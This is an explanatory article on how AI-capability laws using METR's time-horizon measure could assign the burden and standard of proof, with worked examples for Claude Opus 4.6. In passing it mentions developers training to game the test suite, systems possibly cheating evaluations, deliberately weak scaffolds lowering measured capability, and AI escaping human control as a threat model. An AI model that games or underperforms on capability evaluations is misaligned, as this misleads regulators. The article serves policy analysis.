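# Burden and standard of proof for classifying AI systems against a time-horizon threshold

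## What a time-horizon threshold measures and what burden and standard of proof mean

A time-horizon threshold is a legal threshold for AI capability, expressed in hours of human work. A system's time horizon is the length of task at which evaluators predict it will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled human needs for the task. A statute could require a licence for every system above the threshold, or ban such systems. Because every measurement of a time horizon carries error, the statute also has to settle who must prove which side of the threshold a system falls on (the burden of proof) and how convincing that proof must be (the standard of proof).

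Claude Opus 4.6, which the US company Anthropic released in February 2026, shows why those choices matter. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty of the estimate, as 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a law forbids deploying any system with a time horizon above 8 hours, one working day. The best estimate is above that threshold, but the lower end of the interval is below it. An official classifying the system could say that it is probably above the threshold but could not rule out that it is below. Legislators have to specify in the statute whether "probably" is enough and, if it is not, how the official should treat the system in the meantime.

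Newer models have succeeded Opus 4.6, but it remains a useful example because METR published an unusually full account of how it produced the estimate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to go by, takes about 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes 8 hours. When several people finish a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than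 it would an ordinary average. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

The AI system then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight attempts per task; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its running results, describes six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure, and the evaluators fit a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success. It has the form

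p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h: when t equals h, the fraction comes to exactly one half. A computer picks the values of h and β that best fit the observed passes and failures. Many of the tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

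If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to what METR's published figures for Opus 4.6 imply, the curve predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 56% at 8-hour tasks and 30% at 48-hour tasks. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, without a sharp drop at the horizon. A system with the same slope and a horizon of exactly 8 hours would succeed on 50% of attempts at 8-hour tasks. The official in the example is therefore asking the evaluators to distinguish 56% from 50%, with similarly small gaps at other task lengths, and they would need a very large number of tasks to do so.

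METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the result depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. A computer randomly draws a new set of task families from the original data, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was measured at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors said they had no idea whether its true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

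The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide mainly because the test had few tasks hard enough for the model. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 were 8 hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a system passes most of the hardest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls, and a redraw that misses those failures greatly raises the estimate. The interval is therefore lopsided, with an upper end more than five times the estimate and a lower end a little under half of it.

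Since May 2026, METR's results page has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported in November. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Analysts also disagree about the estimates themselves, because other reasonable curves and corrections would change them, as Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and a March note from METR (2026) both found.

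### What the number does not mean

The 12 hours in Opus 4.6's time horizon describe how hard a task is. They do not mean that the model can work unattended for 12 hours, a reading METR explicitly rejects on its results page. When an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a human. A legislator who wants to limit how long a system acts without supervision needs a different measure.

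The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and a system may be far better at some than at others of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company also cannot hand over all work below the horizon, because some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. According to METR's January note, the suite is too small to measure horizons at 99% reliability.

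Adding more separate problems does not make a task longer. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work on which METR measured it. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the system has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

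### Why a law might draw such a line

The idea of a ceiling for AI agents predates the time-horizon measure. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) suggested a "threshold of agency" above which a system could not be used in certain sectors, such as energy, finance and health care.

Two later proposals go into more detail. The first, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), criticises the usual yardstick, the amount of computation used to train a model. Much of an agent's ability to plan now comes from computation at the time of use, which a limit on training misses. Osogami would instead cap the number of actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. Osogami argues that designers can leave plainly dangerous actions off the list of what an agent may do, so any single action is harmless in normal conditions. If experience then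 shows that every sequence of a given length carries very low risk, sequences one action longer are acceptable, and the cap can rise by one. Sequences of thousands or millions of actions have no such record, and the number of dangerous combinations grows with length. Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed cap and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe, and an authority would decide.

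In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose hard limits on agency itself, beyond which nobody could develop or deploy a system. They define agency by how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal, and they hope to measure all three from the model's internal workings. They accept that the method still needs empirical validation.

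Neither proposal uses a time horizon. Boddy and Joseph list the work of Kwa and colleagues among benchmarks that mix up intelligence and agency. This criticism is fair, because a very capable system that needs human approval for every step would still have a long time horizon. But a cap on actions depends on what the developer chooses to count as an action, and nobody has yet shown that the internal readings track agency. Time horizon estimates contain error, but they have already been published for dozens of models. They are also directly relevant to risk, because a system that fails at long tasks is less likely to manage dangerous, highly complex actions. Kwa and colleagues give autonomous weapons development and self-replication outside human control as examples. A threshold set in hours of human work is therefore a limit on capability and only a rough substitute for a limit on autonomy.

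No law in force appears to use a time horizon as its threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), but it sets no numerical threshold for autonomy. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act does not define an agent. The OECD definition, as quoted in *Mind The Gap* (2026), also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, would ban systems that match or exceed human capabilities across a broad range of tasks, but it does not specify a task length.

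### Burdens and standards

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence forward. If a developer has this burden and hands over no test results, the official can rule against the developer without weighing the evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if all the evidence is in and does not reach the required strength. A law can place the two burdens on different parties. In a minority of US states, a criminal defendant who pleads insanity has to produce some evidence of it, after which the prosecution has to prove sanity. An AI statute could similarly require developers to run the tests and hand over the records while the regulator has the burden of persuasion.

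The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. Preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in American civil cases, requires only that a fact be more likely true than not. An official who thinks it 51% likely that Opus 4.6 has a time horizon above 8 hours would find that the regulator had met this standard. Clear and convincing evidence requires that a fact be highly probable, which is stricter than preponderance but less strict than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both standards concern the probability of the fact given all the evidence before the official, which may include the developer's internal tests or customers' experience as well as METR's estimate.

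"95% confidence" means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, and the method worked as intended, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that Opus 4.6's horizon is above 8 hours, or that it lies between 5.3 and 66 hours. A statute can still base a test on it, most simply by requiring the whole interval to lie on one side of the threshold. Such a test is predictable and easy to apply, but it ignores evidence not used to calculate the interval. It can also leave a case undecided when one answer is much more probable than the other, because even a small part of the interval may fall across the threshold.

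### Two rules and three findings

Under a developer-burden rule, a system counts as above the line unless its developer shows that it is below. Under a regulator-burden rule, it counts as below the line unless the regulator shows that it is above. In both, "burden" means the burden of persuasion. Whichever rule applies, the evidence can lead to three findings:

| Finding | Developer-burden rule | Regulator-burden rule |
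|---|---|---|
| Shown to be below the line | Counts as below | Counts as below |
| Shown to be above the line | Counts as above | Counts as above |
| Neither shown | Counts as above | Counts as below |

The choice of rule matters only in the last row, which is where Opus 4.6 falls under the whole-interval test. Its interval includes 8 hours, so Anthropic cannot show that the model is below the threshold and the regulator cannot show that it is above. With the same measurement, the model therefore stays off the market if the developer bears the burden of proof but is allowed on if the regulator does. Under preponderance, the regulator would have the stronger case because the estimate is above the threshold, but a calculation is needed to tell how much stronger.

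Either rule can misclassify a system when the evidence is inconclusive. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 7 hours, the developer-burden rule would have restricted a system that the law permits (a wrong restriction). If it were 12 hours, the regulator-burden rule would have cleared a system that the law restricts (a wrong clearance).

The standard determines how many systems end up in that last row. Preponderance leaves almost none there, because one answer is nearly always slightly more likely than the other. The whole-interval test leaves a broad undecided zone, where neither side can meet the standard. METR's intervals have often run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. With the line at 8 hours, a developer could then show "below" only for a system measured at less than 4 hours, and a regulator could show "above" only for one measured at more than 16. In January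 2026 METR estimated that the horizons of leading models had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, leading models would take nearly nine months to go from 4 hours to 16, and throughout that time the legal status of each new one would depend on who carried the burden. METR also called its readings above 16 hours unreliable, so a regulator relying on that suite would have struggled to show "above" even for a system measured past that point.

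## Defining the fact to be proved

A clause that requires a regulator to prove "a time horizon above 8 hours" is incomplete, because evaluators can calculate a time horizon in several defensible ways. In a March 2026 sensitivity analysis, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 with different curves, tasks and corrections, and got results from about 5 hours to about 12. A developer and a regulator could therefore each bring a sound figure to a hearing but have measured different quantities. Legislators, or the agency that writes the detailed rules, have to specify the success rate, tasks, calculation method and system version. They also have to decide whether the fact to be proved is the system's true capability or its result on an official test.

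### Success rate

METR's formula gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. For Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The model is therefore above an 8-hour threshold at 50% success but far below it at 80%. A system with the same slope would need a 50% horizon of about 80 hours for its 80% horizon to reach 8 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, leading models would take about 14 months to go from a 50% horizon of 8 hours to one of 80 hours.

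The choice of success rate depends partly on the law's purpose. Someone who uses an AI system to break into computer networks can often try again after a failure, so a system that succeeds half the time is already dangerous. Lawmakers have more reason to require 80% in a rule about letting systems do safety-critical work unsupervised.

Evaluators know the 80% figure less well, however. METR fits only two numbers per model, so it does not estimate the top of the curve separately from the middle. As METR pointed out in its January note, a system's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the system gets better at very long tasks, which it passes only 20% of the time, because the improvement can flatten the fitted curve. A developer could in principle bring a system below a threshold set on the 80% horizon by making it more capable. When METR tried other curves in March, recent models' 50% horizons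 fell by up to 35%, but their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

For these reasons, a 50% horizon is the better basis for a legal test. A drafter concerned about reliable work on one-hour tasks can cover roughly the same systems by setting the threshold at a 50% horizon of 10 hours, as long as new systems have slopes similar to Opus 4.6's.

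### Which tasks

METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in its results. Its confidence intervals account for a different draw of similar tasks, but not for a different kind of task.

Even within METR's suite, a reasonable exclusion can change the result. METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks, so a model might have seen them in training. Counting only the private tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but METR found that it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

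Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench, and that a handful of tasks can change a result substantially. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) had made a similar point about the earlier suite. It counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. A developer could aim for those successes by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

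The differences between suites are larger still. In March 2026, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a large gap in the other direction. Using OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use, Naam calculated that METR-style estimates at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the METR-style estimates were reconstructed from another capability index. But even a gap a tenth as large would put Opus 4.6 below an 8-hour threshold.

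A law also cannot simply refer to "METR's suite", because METR keeps changing it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite introduced a month earlier as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed most of it. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If such tasks count towards the legal horizon, a system could fall below a threshold that it would exceed on programming alone, so the drafter has to decide which kind of work the law is about.

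The drafter should also require evidence that the time humans need for the chosen tasks predicts whether AI systems succeed at them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if longer tasks were barely harder for most of the models. It is still possible to calculate a time horizon from such a benchmark, but the result is weak evidence of what the system can do.

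### How long the tasks take people

The human times behind every horizon are uncertain too. METR estimated from the spread among people who completed the same task that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. Where METR relied on an expert's guess, 80% of guesses fall within a factor of 4. Tasks with the longest measured times are likely to rank that high partly because errors made them look longer. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models, whose results depend most on the longest tasks.

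METR tried two corrections. The first counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. For the second, METR added increasing amounts of random error to the human times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation goes beyond any available data, and METR could not rule out a true effect on leading models anywhere from 0 to 60%.

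A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of people who finished a task and ignores those who gave up or failed, so tasks that many people fail look shorter than they are. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors across many tasks partly cancel out. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

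If a system has a published horizon of 7 hours, a regulator could cite the failed human attempts to argue that the figure should be 9 to 10 hours, while the developer could cite METR's noise correction to argue that it should be as low as 3.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to these choices, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but it can put an individual system on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. Legislators can therefore rely on the doubling time to decide how often to revise the threshold, but it does not help an official classify one system.

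The problem will probably grow as evaluators use longer tasks, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each one is expensive. Newsroom America describes the human times for the long tasks in METR's new suite as estimates. Cotra doubts that the measure makes sense at that scale, since a project that would take one person months can often be divided among several people. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed using the calendar time that a large team would need instead. A law with a threshold of several weeks would have to specify whether it means one person's working time or a large team's calendar time.

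### The curve

METR's standard curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but AI systems do occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted curve flatter, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the same results. The highest estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the lowest, and estimates for most other models varied less. METR tested each method by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. The predictions were best when all models had the same slope. With that method, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes, barely above the line in the example.

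Until March 2026, METR's published method also contained a mistake: a term in the code made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The choice of curve matters more for some legislative thresholds than for others. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. Their estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes differed substantially from METR's, and some were outside METR's 95% intervals.

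A legal line at 10 minutes would therefore be a poor choice, because it would separate a system with a 4-minute horizon from one with a 15-minute horizon, although their chances of success are similar at every task length. A small improvement in the system or a small change in the method would be enough to reverse a classification. An 8-hour line does not have this problem on current data, because the relationship between difficulty and human time is close to a straight line above 30 minutes and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. But the data stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat stretch could appear beyond that point. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with every set of horizons. An agency could require that plot before using a new suite.

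### Version and tools

Evaluators test a model by connecting it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read files and see the results of its actions. The same model can have different horizons with different scaffolds, and a developer may release several versions under one name, so the rules should specify the exact version, the scaffold and the limits on computing time. If evaluators give a model a poor scaffold or too few resources, its measured horizon is only a lower bound on what it can do. For a law on public release, the natural choice is to test the most capable combination of version and scaffold that will be available to customers.

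The clause also needs a date. Moss found that four reasonable models of progress fit METR's data equally well but produced very different forecasts. If a rule classified systems by a forecast, such as the horizon that a developer's next model will probably have, the result would depend on which of the four progress models the official preferred. Using a measurement taken shortly before release avoids that choice.

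### One system on both sides of the line

Suppose the regulator has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that Opus 4.6 is above the 8-hour line, but the law does not specify a method. METR's analysis contains all of these figures for the same model, apart from the 8 hours 20 minutes, which follows from its noise-corrected counterpart:

| Method | Tasks | Estimate | Side of an 8-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
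| METR's standard curve | All | 11 h 59 min | Above |
| METR's standard curve | Private only | 7 h 11 min | Below |
| One slope for all models | All | About 8 h 20 min | Above |
| One slope, corrected for noise in human times | All | 7 h 51 min | Below |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise | All | 7 h 38 min | Below |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise | Private only | 5 h 20 min | Below |

The regulator submits the first figure and argues that leaving out five research tasks discards some of the best evidence about long work. Anthropic submits the second and argues that nobody should have to rely on tasks with published solutions. Both arguments are sound. The parties disagree about which tasks count, so running the model more times on the same tasks would not settle the dispute. The law's drafters could have settled it in one sentence by specifying either the full suite or only tasks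 that developers have never been able to see.

Even under a stricter standard of proof, the rules would still need to specify the tasks and the method. Without them, "95% confidence that the horizon is above 8 hours" is not a complete legal test. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, for example, assumes one method. METR found that reasonable changes to the method generally kept the estimate inside that very wide interval. But when it combined private tasks and the noise correction with other curves, two results (5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes) were slightly below the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours.

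### True capability or official test result

Legislators can define the fact to be proved as the system's true time horizon being above 8 hours, in which case a test result is one piece of evidence, or as the system having scored above 8 hours on a designated test. British law similarly has separate offences of driving while unfit through drink and driving with more than a set concentration of alcohol in the breath, whether or not the alcohol affected the driver.

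The true horizon is the figure evaluators would get if they could test the system on an unlimited number of tasks of a given kind, so the law still has to specify the kind. Under a true-capability rule, the parties can dispute the sampling error, the human completion times and the fitted curve, and they can introduce other evidence, such as customers' experience. The official will often remain unsure, so the burden and standard of proof matter a great deal.

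A test-result rule leaves little uncertainty about the fact to be proved. If the designated laboratory reports 7 hours, the system scored 7 hours, whether the standard is preponderance or 95% confidence. The parties can still argue about whether the laboratory followed the procedure or whether the system cheated. However, the test can still mismeasure the system's true horizon, and no official will weigh that error. Suppose the test typically gives a result between half and twice the true horizon, as METR's intervals often suggest. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of systems with a true horizon of 10 hours would score below an 8-hour threshold. Those systems would legally fall below the threshold, and no appeal could correct this, because the official would have made no legal mistake. The agency can compensate by setting the test threshold below the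 horizon it is worried about.

A test-result rule has two other weaknesses. Developers have a reason to train for the test, so most of the tasks should stay secret and the agency should replace them regularly. A system may also have no test result when the agency needs one. METR warns that its measurements can come some time after a model's release and that it skips some releases entirely, because its capacity is limited. A law that depended on such a tester would need to set a default for untested systems and require someone to arrange the test.

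Legislators could also combine the two definitions. The official result could create a rebuttable presumption, meaning the law treats it as the system's true horizon until the other side proves otherwise. This would keep most cases short while still letting a party challenge a plainly wrong result. But any party that can afford to will raise the methodological arguments again.

### Fixing the method in advance

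If the law does not specify the method, each side can calculate the horizon in a dozen ways and submit the most favourable result. Developers would currently have more favourable options, because most of METR's variations lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Regulators could cite the failed human attempts to argue for a higher horizon. If the parties choose their figures after seeing the results, a confidence level no longer limits how often the official is wrong, because that limit holds only when the method did not depend on the outcome.

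An open method makes mistakes easier to correct, but if a statute had adopted METR's code as it stood in January 2026, the error in the curve would have become part of the law. A system that scored 9 hours might have had a correct figure of a little over 7, and its developer could not have relied on the correct figure. A method written into the statute would also go out of date quickly, given that METR's January suite was nearly saturated by February.

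The statute should define the kind of work, the success rate and the threshold, and an agency should publish a numbered version of the test before it applies to anyone. The agency can choose among curves by how well they predict results on tasks left out of the calculation, as METR did and as Nguyen and Fithian did. That criterion favours neither side, and the agency can apply it before it knows which systems will be affected. Parties should remain free to prove that the laboratory departed from the published method or that the code contains an error, but not to substitute another curve because they prefer its result.

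The agency can also test each new version for precision before adopting it. Running more attempts on the same tasks adds less precision than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a system either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, whereas METR's model, which treats attempts as independent, implies about 60%. Because a repeated attempt usually gives the same result as the previous one, an agency that wants narrower intervals needs more tasks.

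New versions of the test suite need transitional rules. When METR (2026) changed its suite in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some models were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. The simplest rule is that a classification made under an old version stands until someone tests the system under the new one, and the agency can order a new test for any system still in use.

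## Deciding who carries the burden

Even a carefully specified test leaves some systems near the threshold undecided, and for those the burden of proof determines the outcome. Many of the familiar arguments about who should bear it come from a broader debate over who should prove that AI is safe, and not all of them apply to classifying systems by time horizon.

### Arguments for a developer burden

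A developer knows far more about its system than any official does. It has the training records, the unreleased versions and the logs of how customers use the product, and it can run the system thousands of times. This is a good reason to make developers produce evidence. It is a weaker reason to make them lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Once an honest developer has handed over its files, the official has the same information, and both may still not know whether the true horizon is 6 hours or 9. (Developers who withhold evidence are a separate problem.)

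A second argument is that whoever chooses to create a risk should bear the uncertainty about it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) takes this view from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designer has to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. It proposes that AI regulators choose categories of harm and set a maximum probability for each. Developers would have to present evidence that their activities stay below these limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the company's security and emergency plans.

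For a time-horizon line, this argument assumes part of what the official has to decide. Every large reactor is hazardous, so a legislature can demand a safety case from anyone who builds one. But an AI system with a true horizon of 5 hours is outside the class an 8-hour line targets, and its developer has not created the risk in question. The argument is stronger when there is already some reason to think a system is near the line, for instance because the developer's previous model measured 4 hours.

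Wrong clearance may also be irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it), people will copy them, and no one can recall the copies if a later test shows the clearance was wrong. A wrong restriction can end as soon as a better test is available. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can still withdraw it after a new test, though it cannot undo harm that has already happened. Irreversibility is therefore a much better argument for placing the burden of proof on developers for open-weight releases than for hosted services.

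The two rules also create different incentives to measure. Under a regulator-burden rule, a poorly measured system stays on the market, so its developer gains nothing from a better test. Under a developer-burden rule, a more precise measurement can get a system approved. If the threshold is 8 hours, a system with a measured horizon of 6 hours fails if its interval runs from 3 to 12 hours but passes if the interval runs from 4.8 to 7.5. Narrowing the interval that much would take roughly ten times as many comparable tasks, which a developer might be willing to pay for.

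A developer that has to show its system falls below the threshold benefits from a bad test, because a poor scaffold lowers the score. An official therefore has to be able to reject an inadequate test, and judging whether a test is adequate takes almost as much expertise as running it.

### Arguments for a regulator burden

The objection that it is hard to prove a negative is strong for AI safety in general. Nobody knows what a conclusive proof that an advanced AI system is safe would look like, so a law that required one would, if read literally, ban AI development. Officials who wanted to avoid a ban would have to accept weaker evidence, which might be thousands of pages that only companies with large compliance departments can produce, or proof of some narrow property that has little to do with danger.

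The probabilities in *Affirmative safety* would be hard to demonstrate. Even if a developer could treat each use of a system as an independent trial, it would need about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one per trial is below 1 in 100,000. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Supporters of placing the burden on developers can reply that the law should require evidence rather than proof, including how hard the developer looked for dangerous behaviour, what methods it used and what it found. A developer can provide that evidence, but the regulator still has to decide how much searching is enough.

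A time-horizon threshold avoids most of this difficulty, because "below 8 hours" is a claim about a number. The developer of a one-hour system can prove that claim on a designated set of tasks. The difficulty returns if the clause does not name the scaffold, because no test covers all the software that customers might build around a system.

The effect of placing the burden on the developer also depends on when the rule applies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may eventually need approval before they start the largest training runs, and that a run should not go ahead if regulators cannot be assured that the risks are low enough. It argues that this would add little work, because companies already plan such runs at length and assess the risks. But nobody can measure the horizon of a model that does not yet exist, so the developer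 would have to rely on a forecast, with the uncertainty that Moss described. A developer-burden rule applied before training would therefore be close to a ban on any system that might plausibly approach the threshold, whereas after training the developer can at least run the test.

Putting the burden on developers also raises an objection of principle, that people may do as they like unless the state can justify stopping them. In the United States this could become a constitutional problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must prove that a film lacks constitutional protection. If courts treated the release of an AI model as speech, a clause that puts the burden on the developer might fail for the same reason. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends approval schemes like those for drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants, arguing that their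 procedures give developers enough legal protection even if the First Amendment covers language models. That defence is incomplete unless the procedures also meet *Freedman*'s requirement on the burden of proof. The problem largely disappears if courts treat the model as a product.

Finally, strict rules may hold back careful developers while less careful ones release first. This objection applies to any binding limit that some developers can escape, but it is stronger against a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers, because such a rule restricts more of the systems near the threshold.

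### The precautionary principle

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a more general argument for acting under uncertainty. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. Under this principle, governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction from AI is, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it highly probable.

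The weaker form of the precautionary principle rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it does not settle who carries the burden of proof. A regulator who has to show that a system is probably above the threshold can still act without scientific certainty. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, set out a stronger version that puts the burden on the proponent of an activity. A rule that puts the burden on the developer applies that version to AI.

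The main criticism of the precautionary principle is that restriction carries risks too. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint that the principle threatens to be "paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". If a possible harm is enough to block an action, it can also block a restriction. Keeping a capable system off the market might delay a medical treatment, or leave network defenders without a tool that attackers already have.

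One reply, which Sunstein himself has proposed, is to limit the precautionary principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms. Wrongly exempting a system is then worse than wrongly restricting it, as long as the harm from restriction is smaller or easier to repair. For an AI statute, this reply works only if crossing the threshold has some connection with catastrophe. If legislators set the threshold where they expect systems to become able to escape human control, precaution is a serious argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It is a weak argument if crossing the threshold only requires the developer to file a report.

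A law can also apply precaution twice, once in the threshold and again in the burden of proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends both margins of safety in thresholds and an affirmative safety approach, to err on the side of safety. Suppose legislators fear systems with horizons above 16 hours and set the threshold at 8 to be safe. If developers must then show that the whole interval is below 8 hours, they will typically need a measured horizon below 4, a quarter of the level that caused the concern. Legislators may want that much caution, but they should choose it deliberately.

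### New drugs: the applicant proves safety and effect

Supporters of placing the burden on developers often point to US drug law. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and the applicant must provide full reports of the studies on its safety and "substantial evidence" that it works. The statutory definition of that phrase, which *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson* (1970) quotes in full, requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. The definition doesn't specify how probable the effect must be.

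Missing evidence counts against the applicant. The FDA's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), make "insufficient information" about safety a ground by itself for refusing an application. The burden also applied to products already on sale. After Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, one company submitted no well-controlled studies of its citrus bioflavonoid drugs, and the FDA withdrew their approvals. The company argued unsuccessfully before the U.S. Supreme Court that its drugs were exempt.

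The separate ground for insufficient information addresses bad tests. A drug trial may reveal no side effects only because it is small, just as a weak scaffold may hide an AI system's abilities. An AI statute could copy the provision and let officials refuse clearance when a test was too weak to detect a time horizon above the threshold.

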